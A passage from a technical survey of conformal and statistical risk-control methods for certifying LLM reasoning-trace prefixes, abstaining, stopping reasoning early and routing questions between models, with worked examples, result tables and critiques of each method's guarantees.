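In the Pokémon card attempt that ends in 31, the first two steps score below 0.01, and the step with the wrong total of 104 scores 0.473. The calibrated threshold is 0.156, so CROP keeps only the first two steps. When a model continued from those steps, it computed the total as 90 − 8 + 14 = 96 and reached the correct answer, 33.

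The last four steps of the original attempt, from the percentage to the final answer of 31, all score 0.043 or less. A filter that compared each step separately with 0.156 would have kept them, including the wrong answer. CROP removes them because they come after the cut.

The scores do not have to be probabilities. In an arithmetic example from the same paper, the threshold is 0.995, and CROP correctly keeps two steps that score above 0.95. The scoring model in that example was trained with extra weight on the rare erroneous steps, which pushes its scores up.

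A 5% limit on contamination is a share of all traces, including those with no errors. About 21% of the GSM8K traces contained an error, and 5.1% of all GSM8K traces had one in the kept prefix, so CROP failed on about a quarter of the erroneous traces. On Arithmetic, a set of nested calculations, 8.3% of traces contained an error and 4.3% had one in the kept prefix, so CROP failed on about half of the erroneous traces. If a reader knows that the final answer is wrong, the chance that the kept prefix contains an error is much higher than 5%.

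### Why ranking accuracy is a poor guide

Cheung and colleagues tested CROP on six datasets at α = 0.05. With the scoring method chosen for each dataset, average contamination was between 4.3% and 5.1%, but the share of the trace that CROP kept varied much more. The table compares a step verifier's scores with those of a logistic regression that combines the verifier's scores with trace features such as step length, position and token probabilities. AUROC is the probability that a random erroneous step scores higher than a random correct one.

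| Dataset | Verifier alone: AUROC | Kept | Verifier plus trace features: AUROC | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 0.94 | 98% | 0.97 | 97% |
| GSM8K | 0.87 | 82% | 0.88 | 63% |
| ProcessBench | 0.88 | 47% | 0.89 | 42% |
| PRM800K | 0.93 | 67% | 0.99 | 90% |
| PRMBench | 0.80 | 5% | 0.83 | 22% |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.45 | 1% | 0.99 | 28% |

On the first three datasets, CROP kept less when it used the score with the higher AUROC. AUROC pools all the steps and ignores their order, but CROP stops at the first score above the threshold. Suppose a sound ten-step trace has one false alarm. CROP keeps one step if the false alarm is on step 2 and nine if it is on step 10, but AUROC treats both cases the same.

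Cheung and colleagues also prove that two scoring methods with perfect AUROC can keep different numbers of steps. In their example, a trace has two correct steps followed by an error. One method scores the steps 0.7, 0.0 and 0.8, and the other scores them 0.0, 0.4 and 0.8. If the only thresholds on the list are 0.5 and 0.9, calibration selects 0.5. The first method then keeps nothing, while the second keeps two steps. The difference disappears if the list also includes 0.75, so the example depends on a coarse list.

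A coarse list of thresholds may also explain the verifier's poor result on PRMBench. The verifier kept only 5% of the trace, with 0.6% contamination, well below the 5% limit. The thresholds were 0.01 apart, and when a verifier scores most steps near zero, one threshold can be too strict and the next too permissive. For Arithmetic and GSM8K, the thresholds were quantiles of the scores on separate training traces, which avoids this problem.

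The share kept also depends on the data. Random scores kept 62% of the trace on Arithmetic, where errors are rare. On PRM800K, a score based only on surface features such as step length, position and punctuation kept 89%. The high figures on these two datasets are therefore weaker evidence of the verifier's quality than the 82% on GSM8K, where random scores kept 27%. A user should compare scores by how much they keep on separate labelled traces, and include a random score as a baseline.

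### Keeping part of a trace instead of all or nothing

A simpler system accepts or rejects each trace as a whole. With the same scores and α = 0.05, CROP kept 81.6% of the steps on GSM8K, while the simpler system kept 77.9%. On Arithmetic, they kept 97.2% and 95.8%. CROP also cut traces closer to the ideal point, just before the first error. On GSM8K, it missed this point by 11.7% of the trace's length on average, compared with 15.9% for the simpler system.

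CROP's advantage depends on the target α. On GSM8K at α = 0.1, CROP kept 90.2% against 86.6%. At α = 0.025, it kept 54.2% against 56.4%, a difference that could be due to the choice of splits. CROP also accepted slightly fewer complete traces when the two datasets were pooled (83.7% against 86.5% with the verifier's scores). It probably needs a stricter threshold because it also keeps the beginnings of traces that the simpler system would reject, and some of those beginnings contain errors.

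Long traces were less reliable, with contamination of 9.7% for those with ten or more steps, compared with 2.8% to 4.8% for those with two to nine. The Arithmetic and GSM8K traces averaged about seven steps, but reasoning models can produce traces with hundreds, so CROP may be less reliable for them.

### Regenerating from the certified prefix

A new solution can start from a certified prefix. Cheung and colleagues gave four small models each problem with one of four kinds of context: no trace, the full trace, the full trace only when the all-or-nothing rule accepted it, or the CROP prefix. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column compares CROP with the best alternative within each data split, so it can differ slightly from a comparison of the averages.

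| Dataset | Model | No trace | Full trace | All or nothing | CROP prefix | CROP minus best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Gemma 4 E4B | 80.5 | 79.9 | 83.4 | 88.7 | +5.3 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5 | 90.8 | 90.3 | 92.4 | +1.0 |
| Arithmetic | DeepSeek-R1-8B | 63.9 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 85.0 | +5.5 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 87.3 | 90.5 | 89.4 | −1.2 |
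| GSM8K | Gemma 4 E4B | 82.3 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 88.3 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5 | 85.1 | 86.3 | 87.6 | +1.0 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1-8B | 70.0 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 87.4 | +1.8 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 73.9 | −1.2 |

CROP did best in five of the eight settings. But the models regenerated every solution, including those that were already correct. Llama's reported rates of fixing wrong answers and making right ones wrong imply that the original answers were correct on about 92% of Arithmetic problems and 76% of GSM8K problems. Compared with keeping those answers, regenerating from the CROP prefix therefore lowered accuracy on Arithmetic for every model except Qwen, whose accuracy stayed about the same. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points for three models and lowered it by about 2 for Llama. Regenerating only when CROP has removed something would make more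 sense.

Output limits also affected the comparison. In all four of the paper's examples of successful repair, the attempt without a trace hit a limit of 160 or 192 tokens before finishing. A prefix that contains half the calculation leaves less to write, so part of CROP's gain may come from needing fewer tokens to finish.

Whether regeneration helps depends heavily on where the trace is cut. The next table shows how many percentage points CROP gained or lost against each alternative on traces with a wrong answer and a labelled error.

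| Position of the cut | Against no trace | Against the full trace | Against all or nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier than necessary | +5.7 | +21.9 | +9.0 |
| Just before the first error | +5.9 | +20.3 | +8.7 |
| After the first error | −20.1 | −1.4 | −4.3 |

When the prefix contains the error, the model tends to build on it and does much worse than if it had started from the question alone. It does about equally badly with the full trace, because the full trace contains the same error. Cutting the trace too early does little harm in comparison, since the model can redo the missing steps.

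Other experiments show the same pattern. When *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) kept the first 75% of each trace and regenerated the rest, flawed reasoning usually continued in the new part. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), short flawed beginnings lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems by about 20 percentage points. Sharing progress between parallel attempts reduced the drop to about 8 points.

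A model can still go wrong when it restarts from an error-free prefix. In one problem, Becca has 12 more cards than Smendrick, who has 3 × 47 = 141. CROP kept 14 correct steps and removed the line that wrongly gave Becca's total as 147. Llama made the same mistake when it continued from that prefix, although it got the correct answer, 153, from the question alone. A Llama-family model had written the original traces, and Cheung and colleagues suggest that shared tendencies help explain Llama's poor results. On Arithmetic problems where the original answer was wrong, Llama repeated that answer 32% of the time with the CROP prefix, compared with 13% with no trace and 74% with the full trace.

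Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, choose where to cut a trace by whether regenerating from that point succeeds, without step labels. They took failed Qwen3-4B traces on AIME 2026 problems, cut each at ten points and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. In the traces they show, the success rate was high for early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. Adding "wait" or "solve with a different way" to the model's own text barely helped, but putting the same words in a new user message helped considerably. Their full method, which trains a small network to choose the cut, raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3% across four models and six benchmarks, but gives no guarantee about the kept text.

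### Stopping while the argument grows

CROP needs a finished trace, whereas Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning (ITCR), which Wang, Shi and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, applies a calibrated threshold during generation. After each new claim, ITCR scores the whole dependency graph so far and stops when the score exceeds the threshold. It then returns the last graph within the threshold.

The score for a graph U is

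S(U) = B(U) + c × number of claims in U.

B is a learned measure of doubt between 0 and 1. A small neural network computes it from the shape of the graph and from summary statistics of the claims' recurrence scores. The size penalty c is meant to make the score rise as the graph grows.

ITCR can meet either of two targets with probability at least 1 − α:

- **No false claim kept.** For each calibration trace that contains a false claim, the user records S when the first false claim enters. With m such traces, the threshold is the kth smallest of these scores, where k is α(m + 1), rounded down.
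- **No true claim missed.** The output may still include false claims. The user records S for the smallest graph that contains all the true claims, and sets the threshold at the usual split conformal quantile.

The proof in the paper's appendix has "largest" where the first rule needs "smallest". With 99 erroneous traces and α = 0.1, using the 10th smallest score lets a false claim through on at most 10% of erroneous traces, but using the 10th largest would let one through on about 90%.

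Calibrating only on erroneous traces makes the first target stricter than CROP's, because it limits the failure rate among those traces, while CROP limits the rate across all traces. If half of all traces are error-free, a 10% limit among the rest means at most 5% failures overall.

On MATH at α = 0.1, 90.8% of ITCR's outputs contained no false claim, and ITCR kept 35% of the claims on average. Coverage this close to 90% is slightly surprising, because error-free traces should have raised it. The standard deviation across 100 splits was 7 points, which suggests that the test sets were small. The tests used solutions that other researchers had already collected and labelled, rather than generating new ones.

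The learned score was not clearly worthwhile on MATH. A variant that replaced B with the highest doubt of any single claim kept 36% of the claims with 94.2% coverage, both slightly better than with the learned score. At α = 0.05, the variant kept 33% with 93.8% coverage, while the learned score kept 22% with 94.3%. Under the paper's tolerance of one percentage point, the learned score's result is valid and the variant's is a violation, although both fall short of 95%. The learned score kept more claims than the variant on GSM8K and on a question-answering dataset at both levels.

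With the second target at α = 0.1, ITCR removed only 4% to 10% of the claims, depending on the dataset, and left an average of about half a false claim per graph. True and false claims often alternate. In the card attempt, for example, the wrong total comes before a true statement that 32 water cards remain, so keeping every true claim means also keeping the wrong total.

### Whether the size penalty secures the guarantee

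The proofs assume that S never falls as the graph grows. B can fall, for instance when a new claim looks reassuring, so c must be large enough to make up for it. Suppose a solution has four claims:

| Claims so far | B | S with c = 0.05 | S with c = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.05 |

With c = 0.05, S falls at the fourth claim. With c = 0.2, it doesn't.

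In general, c must be at least κ, the largest drop in B per added claim over all possible inputs and all ways of extending their graphs. Nobody can compute this maximum, so Wang, Shi and colleagues measure the largest drop on each calibration trace and start from a high quantile of these values. The largest drops on a few calibration traces may therefore exceed the chosen c. Because B stays between 0 and 1, c = 1 would always be enough, but size would then dominate the score and generation would stop after almost the same number of claims on every problem.

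A drop in S can break the second guarantee but not the first. Suppose c = 0.05 and the threshold is 0.5, so generation stops before the third claim. If the fourth claim is the last true one, calibration records a score of 0.45 and counts the solution as a success, even though the output misses that claim. If the fourth claim is instead the first false one, calibration counts a failure that doesn't occur, because generation has already stopped. The first guarantee needs no condition on c, since the system can reach a false claim only if the score at that point is within the threshold.

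In the paper's test on MATH, violations became rarer as c increased and disappeared once c exceeded the typical drops in the calibration data. This is reassuring but doesn't prove that the bound holds for new inputs. If 50 traces showed no violations, the true rate could still be almost 6%. The probability of missing a true claim is at most α plus the probability that an earlier, higher score stops generation too soon. With α = 0.1 and a violation rate of 6%, the second target's guaranteed coverage would fall from 90% to 84%.

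Choosing c from the calibration traces also breaks the rule that the score must be fixed in advance, so the traces used to train B would be a better source. A simpler solution, which makes κ unnecessary, is to calibrate on the highest value of S reached so far instead of its current value. This running maximum can't fall, and it exceeds the threshold exactly when generation stops, so the rank argument works for both targets with any c, including zero. CROP also uses the highest score up to the first error.

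### What each method loses when it is wrong

| | CROP | ITCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it acts | After the trace is complete | After each new claim |
| Labels for calibration | Position of the first error | First false claim for one target, all true claims for the other |
| Other requirements | Step scores | A dependency graph, repeated samples and labelled graphs to train B |
| After an early false alarm | Sound steps lose their certification but still exist | The model never writes the remaining steps |

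The graph makes little difference when each step depends only on the one before, as in 45 of the 50 GSM8K solutions that Wang, Shi and colleagues examined. ITCR's output is then the beginning of the solution, as with CROP.

An early false alarm does more harm in ITCR because it leaves no finished solution to review and possibly no answer. One remedy is to rewrite the suspicious step and continue from there. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected 43% of wrong answers and spoiled 16% of right ones, compared with 12% and 70% for a version that filtered finished solutions. The paper summarises such results by subtracting the second rate from the first. But at the rates for rewriting, a system that already answers more than about 73% of questions correctly would still lose accuracy overall, because it has more right answers to spoil. The conformal guarantee also doesn't cover text generated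 after the rewrite.

Acting during generation saved few tokens in this experiment. With Llama, ITCR used about 1,920 tokens per problem, compared with about 2,090 for the version that filtered afterwards.

### Traces that correct themselves

Both methods work best when a trace is sound up to some point and unreliable after it, but reasoning models often check their earlier steps and sometimes correct them. *ReasoningFlow* found that models checked a step mid-reasoning an average of 19.1 times per trace. When a check led to a correction, the corrected step was more likely to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer. QwQ-32B's traces on AIME problems averaged about 456 steps. If the first error in such a trace is at step 20, the clean beginning is about 4% of the steps, even if the model fixes the mistake in the next sentence.

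*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels whether an error carries over into later steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes judging only the argument that remains after removing everything the model has retracted. Under this standard, a prefix containing a mistake could still pass if it also contains the correction.

However, the loss is then no longer one-way. Raising λ can turn a failure back into a success, because a prefix that ends just after the mistake fails while a longer one that includes the correction passes. Counting a prefix as a failure whenever a shorter one fails would make the loss one-way, but it would bring back CROP's original standard. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that when the user chooses among m thresholds with n calibration problems, the error rate can exceed α by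 an amount of order √(log m / n). With 201 thresholds and 264 traces, this quantity is 0.14, far too large for a 5% target. With 10,000 traces, it is 0.023. Learn-then-Test is a better choice for small samples because it doesn't need a one-way loss.

The scores would also have to distinguish useful corrections from signs that the reasoning is going wrong. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems. Early, isolated corrections were often compatible with correct reasoning, while incorrect traces more often had clusters of serious backtracking near the end. A step score that accounted for the timing and clustering of corrections might avoid cutting a trace at its first harmless slip.

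## Giving one answer: when to stop reasoning and when to abstain

The reliable beginning of a trace often ends before the answer, but many users want either a single answer or a statement that the system has none. The system can use one threshold for abstaining and another for stopping its reasoning. Stopping early saves tokens but risks ending the trace before the right answer appears.

### Abstaining when the samples disagree

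*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal risk control to decide when to return "I don't know" instead of a language model's answer. In the simplest version, the model generates one answer at temperature zero and ten more at temperature 0.9. The score is the number of extra answers that agree with the first. The system returns the first answer if the score reaches a calibrated threshold, and otherwise abstains. As in the earlier abstention example, only a returned wrong answer counts as a failure.

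The method uses the model itself to judge whether two answers agree. The prompt includes the question, because "London" and "Paris" contradict each other as the capital of France but are equally good replies to a request for any European capital. In tests with Gemini Pro, the method kept the error rate within its limit. It abstained less than a version that scored answers by their log-probability on a dataset with long answers, and the two did about equally well on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

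Agreement between answers can't reveal an error the model makes every time. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer all eleven times on 6% of questions. These questions get the highest possible score, so any threshold that lets the system answer some questions also lets it answer these. A 5% error limit then forces the system to abstain on every question.

### Errors among all questions and among answered questions

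Conformal abstention limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. A user who has just received an answer is more likely to care about the share of returned answers that are wrong. The two can differ greatly:

| Questions answered, out of 1,000 | Wrong answers allowed by a 5% limit over all questions | Error rate among the answers | Wrong answers allowed by a 5% limit over answered questions |
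| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 50 |
| 400 | 50 | 12.5% | 20 |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 5 |

A system that answers one question in ten can be wrong half the time and still meet a 5% limit over all questions.

Conformal risk control cannot simply use the error rate among answered questions, because that rate can rise and fall as the threshold loosens. With a strict threshold, a model might answer 100 questions and get 2 wrong, an error rate of 2%. A looser threshold adds 50 answers, 5 of them wrong, which raises the rate to 4.7%. Loosening it again adds 100 answers, only 1 of them wrong, and the rate falls to 3.2%.

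Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, a paper at the AI conference AAAI, bound this rate directly. The method works as follows:

1. For each threshold on the model's uncertainty, count the calibration questions it would answer and the wrong answers among them.
2. Compute the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which so few wrong answers would still have probability at least δ.
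3. Use the loosest threshold whose bound is at most α.

The bound is at most α when the binomial test from Learn-then-Test passes, where n is now the number of answered questions. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a threshold that leaves fewer than 29 calibration questions answered cannot pass the test, even with no errors.

This minimum conflicts with COIN's formula, which selects the loosest threshold such that it and every stricter threshold pass. Taken literally, the formula would select no threshold, because the strictest ones answer too few questions to pass. Elsewhere the paper describes choosing the loosest threshold that passes, on the grounds that the error rate nearly always rises with the threshold. But that gives many thresholds a chance to pass by luck, so the failure probability can exceed δ. A user can avoid this with fixed-sequence testing from strict to loose, starting at a threshold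 that answers enough questions in a separate sample.

In the experiments, average error rates among answered questions stayed below the limits. With Qwen2.5-14B and a 15% limit, the rate was 14.2% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, and 12.6% on TriviaQA. On CommonsenseQA, COIN kept 85% of the correct answers at this limit, while an earlier method, conformal alignment, kept 49%. With a 19% limit, COIN kept all of them, probably because the model was wrong on only about 16.5% of all questions.

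The paper also reports that a looser bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, sometimes kept more correct answers than the exact one. That cannot happen on the same calibration data, because the Hoeffding bound is never lower than the exact one. The scoring probably explains the result, because it counted a run as keeping no correct answers if its measured error rate exceeded the limit. The exact bound allows error rates closer to the limit, so more of its runs would have exceeded it and scored zero. The answers in these tests were at most 32 tokens long, so the results provide little evidence about long reasoning traces.

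### Asking for an answer before the trace ends

Stopping a trace early requires the answer the model would give at that point. To get this provisional answer, Dong and colleagues give the model the question and the first B tokens of its trace, add the marker that ends the reasoning and the words "Final answer:", and let the model complete the line. The system does this on a copy of the trace, so the original can continue if the stopping rule is not met.

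In the ages problem, where the correct answer is 109, the provisional answer was 112 after 256 tokens and 109 after 512. A system that stops at 512 generates 517 tokens including the answer, compared with 1,065 for full reasoning. Repeated checks each add only a few tokens because the answers are short. Seven checks in this problem would have added about 30 tokens if the server could reuse the reasoning it had already processed.

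The rule still has to decide when a provisional answer is good enough, without knowing the correct one.

### Stopping when the answer has settled

*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) stops reasoning when a probe on the model's hidden states predicts that more reasoning will not change the answer. The method divides the trace into steps and averages the model's last-layer activations over each step. The probe, a linear classifier, uses these averages to estimate the probability that the provisional answer matches the answer at the full token budget. Reasoning stops when this probability, smoothed over ten steps, reaches a threshold set with Learn-then-Test.

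In one trace of 48 steps, a model had to find the remainder when a term of a sequence is divided by 1,000. It reached the correct answer, 63, at step 38, and the probe's probability jumped from 0.34 to 0.72. The probability fell to 0.48 as the model rechecked its work, then rose to 0.985 at step 41, when the model got 63 again.

Wu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the provisional answer is correct. This probe was overconfident. Its target is a more basic problem, because if the model never solves some of the questions, even full reasoning may exceed the permitted error rate, leaving no safe setting. Predicting whether the provisional answer matches the full-length answer avoids this problem, because the two are the same when the trace runs to the end. It also requires no answer key.

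The experiments used 1,000 difficult maths and science questions, with 500 for training, 450 for calibration and 50 for testing. On the test questions, the method used up to 60% fewer reasoning tokens with little effect on accuracy. On three other benchmarks the savings reached 20%, and in the worst case the method only matched a fixed token budget. With 50 test questions, a measured error rate of 10% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so this is only weak evidence that error rates match their targets.

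The guarantee also limits the probe's error, and only indirectly how often stopping changes the answer. The calibrated loss is 1 − f if the stopped answer matches the full-length answer and f if it doesn't, where f is the probe's probability. If the system stops only when f is at least λ, every changed answer adds at least λ to the total loss, so the share of changed answers is at most α/λ. For α = 0.1 and λ = 0.8, that limit is 12.5%. The paper also applies the binomial test to this loss, although the test is exact only for losses of 0 or 1. Setting the loss to 1 when the stopped answer differs from the full-length answer, and 0 otherwise, would fix both problems.

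### Stopping when confident and giving up when stuck

When a model's answer stops changing, the model may have solved the problem or may be stuck. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh et al., ICML 2026) treats these cases differently. Its system returns the provisional answer when the model's confidence reaches an upper threshold and gives up when confidence falls to or below a lower one.

A constant lower threshold would trigger only when confidence drops. The paper therefore uses one that rises as the model spends tokens:

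lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(ω − sB))).

Here ω is the number of tokens so far, B is the token budget, and l and u are the lowest and highest values of the threshold. The threshold is halfway between l and u when the fraction s of the budget has been used, and c sets how steeply it rises. For example, if l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5, c = 0.001 and B = 10,000, the threshold is 0.04 after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. If the model's confidence stays at 0.3, the system stops without answering after about 4,300 tokens.

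Each exit has one loss for the risk limit and another for efficiency:

| Exit | Loss for the risk limit | Loss for efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper (answer) | 1 if the answer is wrong, 0 otherwise | Share of the budget spent after the first correct provisional answer |
| Lower (give up) | Share of the current and remaining steps at which the provisional answer is correct | Steps so far with a wrong provisional answer, as a share of all steps in the budget |

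Suppose the budget is ten steps, the system gives up at step 6, and the provisional answer would have been correct only at steps 9 and 10. The risk loss is then 2/5, or 0.4, although full reasoning would have solved the problem. A 5% limit on this loss can therefore let the system miss correct answers on more than 5% of questions, and on up to 12.5% if each miss has a loss of 0.4.

The upper loss also misses some errors. The paper's formula assigns zero loss to a question that never reaches either threshold, even if the answer at the end of the budget is wrong. To limit all wrong answers, a user must either make the system abstain in that case or count those errors in the loss.

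To choose the settings, the procedure computes the average risk loss of each candidate on n graded questions and adds a safety margin of

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

A candidate passes if the sum is at most α, and the procedure selects the most efficient passing candidate. It sets the upper threshold first, then holds it fixed while setting the steepness of the lower threshold. The candidates can use different confidence signals, such as the probability of the provisional answer or the output of a probe.

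The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is wide for small samples. For n = 50 and δ = 0.05, it is 17.3 percentage points, so no candidate can pass with α below 17.3%, even if it makes no errors. The exact binomial bound for no errors in 50 questions is 5.8%. The margin is valid only for a single candidate fixed in advance. Wang, Suresh and colleagues mention dividing δ by the number of candidates but did not do this in the experiments. They also assume that risk only rises or only falls as each setting increases.

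Adding a lower threshold can reduce the error rate over all questions while raising it among answered questions. Suppose the system gives confident answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 48 of them wrong, which is 4.8% of all questions and 8% of those answered. Adding the lower threshold makes it give up on 6 of the wrong answers and 150 of the right ones. The error rate over all questions falls to 4.2%, but the rate among answered questions rises to 9.5%. The paper's guarantee could fail in this way, according to its appendix. That warning applies to the rate among answered questions, while the loss in the main text averages over all questions.

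The main test of the guarantee used Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with 40 random splits that each used 50 problems for calibration. With the safety margin, the measured risk stayed below the limit, as expected given the margin's width. Without the margin, many individual runs exceeded the limit, especially for the lower threshold, which has more settings to fit.

The signal that was most efficient on the calibration questions generally gave the best trade-off on the test questions. For Qwen3-8B, that signal was consistently a probe. But the probe was trained on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and evaluated on AIME problems from 1983 to 2025, so its advantage may be smaller on new problems.

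The lower threshold is most useful when the model cannot solve many of the questions. When three-quarters of the questions were solvable, the upper threshold alone achieved most of the reduction in token use. When at least half were unsolvable, it achieved little, because confidence in many traces never reached the threshold and they ran to the end of the budget. Adding the lower threshold then reduced token use at similar accuracy. Most solvable questions stopped at the upper threshold, and most unsolvable ones stopped at the lower.

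### Lost answers and the fixed-budget comparison

A stopping rule may look efficient compared with full reasoning even if it does no better than cutting every trace at the same length. Dong and colleagues therefore compared a learned stopping rule with a fixed token budget. They held both to the same limit on how often stopping early turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

The learned rule prompts the model for a provisional answer at up to 14 points in the trace. A logistic regression then estimates whether stopping is safe, meaning that the provisional answer is correct or that full reasoning would be wrong anyway. The regression's eight features include the number of tokens so far, the model's confidence in the answer, how often the answer has repeated, and how often words such as "wait" appear. Learn-then-Test sets the threshold of the learned rule and the length of the fixed budget.

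The comparison covered 15 combinations of four models and five benchmarks, with α and δ both at 0.05. The learned rule saved 22.7% of generated tokens on average, and the fixed budget saved 20.5%. Neither was better throughout, as these examples show:

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy of full reasoning | Saved by fixed budget | Saved by learned rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 33.6% | 50.6% |
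| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 92.2% | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 63.0% | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 82.3% | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, R1-Llama-8B | 60.4% | 30.2% | 23.9% |
| GSM8K, R1-Llama-8B | 65.8% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The fixed budget does well on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, partly because the models get 18% to 41% of its questions wrong even with full reasoning. Stopping early on those questions cannot lose a correct answer, and the fixed budget shortens every one of their traces that runs past its limit. On GPQA-Diamond, some correct answers appear very late. A single budget has to be long enough for those questions, while the learned rule can stop earlier on the others.

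Rules based on a single signal, such as confidence or repeated answers, saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations, even when the procedure could choose among four of them. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the 5% limit. If a signal is sometimes high for a wrong answer that full reasoning would have corrected, only a very cautious threshold can meet the limit.

A probe on hidden states, similar to Thought Calibration, did not help much either. With Qwen3-8B it saved 14.1% on MATH-500, about as much as the fixed budget, and 18.9% on MMLU-Pro, where the fixed budget saved 31.1%. This was one linear probe on one model, and a better probe might do more.

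The ranking also depends on the limit α and on prices. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the better method changed at least once as α rose from 5% to 20%. Repeated checks become expensive if the provider charges for the earlier reasoning each time the system sends it back. When this repeated input cost a quarter as much as output, the learned rule with 14 checks saved nothing on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, while the fixed budget still saved 23.6%. A user can test both methods on the same calibration set, with δ divided between them, and deploy whichever passes at the lower cost. This approach saved 23.7% on average when repeated input was free.

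The choice of statistical test mattered even more. Replacing the exact binomial test with Hoeffding's inequality reduced the learned rule's average saving from 22.7% to 0.9%. Conformal Thinking uses Hoeffding's inequality for its safety margin, so using an exact test for its upper threshold would probably let it stop much earlier at strict limits.

Another option is to train the model to reason less. AdaptThink-7B, a fine-tuned version of one of the four models, used 56.3% fewer tokens on MATH-500 than the original and was slightly more accurate. Questions that the original answered correctly and AdaptThink-7B did not made up 3.4% of all questions on MATH-500 and 9.5% on MMLU-Pro. Fine-tuning can save far more tokens than early stopping, but it does not guarantee a limit on these losses.

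### Deciding whether to reason at all

Some systems decide whether to use a reasoning model before any reasoning starts. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) combines a reasoning model with a model that answers directly and uses less computation. It measures the direct model's uncertainty on each question, and sends the question to the reasoning model if the uncertainty exceeds a calibrated threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the combined system's average performance loss relative to always using the reasoning model stays within the user's tolerance.

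The guarantee holds on average over all questions, and *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that it does not extend to particular groups of questions. If geometry makes up 10% of the questions, a system within a 3% limit could lose 30% of the geometry questions and none of the others.

CP-Router, which Su, Lin and colleagues designed for multiple-choice questions, uses split conformal prediction to build a prediction set from the plain model's probabilities for the options. If the set contains one option, the system returns the plain model's answer. Otherwise, it sends the question to the reasoning model.

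With Llama-3.1-8B as the plain model and a version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the reasoning model, CP-Router used 6% to 14% fewer tokens on six benchmarks than using the reasoning model for every question. Its accuracy ranged from 1.9 percentage points below that baseline to 1.8 points above it.

The coverage guarantee applies to the plain model's prediction sets, not to the answers that CP-Router returns. Suppose the sets have 90% coverage and half of them contain a single option. If all the misses occur in those single-option sets, the plain model is wrong on 20% of the questions it keeps. The guarantee does not cover the reasoning model's answers. CP-Router also chooses α based on the sizes of the prediction sets on the test questions, to separate easy questions from hard ones. The coverage theorem assumes an α fixed in advance, so even the guarantee for the sets does not strictly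 apply. CP-Router is best seen as a practical routing rule that uses conformal sets to measure uncertainty.

### When full reasoning is wrong

A limit on error relative to full reasoning does not measure how often full reasoning is right. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026), which presents a related method for routing questions, splits the total error into the reasoning model's own error and the extra error from replacing that model with a cheaper one. The method controls only the extra error.

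Results from Dong and colleagues show how large the first part can be. On MMLU-Pro, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation was wrong on 41% of questions with full reasoning. The learned stopping rule lost 3.0% of questions, within its 5% limit, but about 43% of the answers it returned were wrong.

Stability is not evidence of correctness either. In the ages problem, the provisional answer was 99 at both of the first two checks, so a rule that stops when two consecutive checks agree would have returned 99. Calibration would have counted this as a lost answer because full reasoning reaches 109. If full reasoning had also ended at 99, the answer would still have been wrong, but calibration would have recorded no loss.

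Stable errors of this kind may be common among hard questions. Wu and colleagues found that their method tended to shorten traces on problems the model could not solve even with its full budget. This is a sensible way to save tokens, but the system still returns a wrong answer that a user cannot tell from a right one. If the system gives up instead, as in Conformal Thinking, the user at least learns that the model made no progress.

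Someone who needs to limit wrong answers can calibrate the whole system with wrong answers as the loss. Suppose full reasoning solves 80% of questions and the user will accept wrong answers on at most 10%. Changing when the system stops will probably not be enough, since a system that never stops early is wrong on 20%. The system also has to abstain on some questions, for example when its confidence at the stopping point is too low.

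Learn-then-Test can calibrate the stopping and abstention thresholds together, with a loss of 1 whenever the system returns a wrong answer. With 500 calibration problems, δ = 0.05 and 20 pairs of thresholds, a pair can pass with up to 31 wrong answers after the Bonferroni correction. If the user wants to limit the error rate among answered questions instead, the test can use only the questions that each pair answers. A pair that answers 200 of the 500 can then pass with at most 8 wrong answers.

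## Checking the guarantee in use

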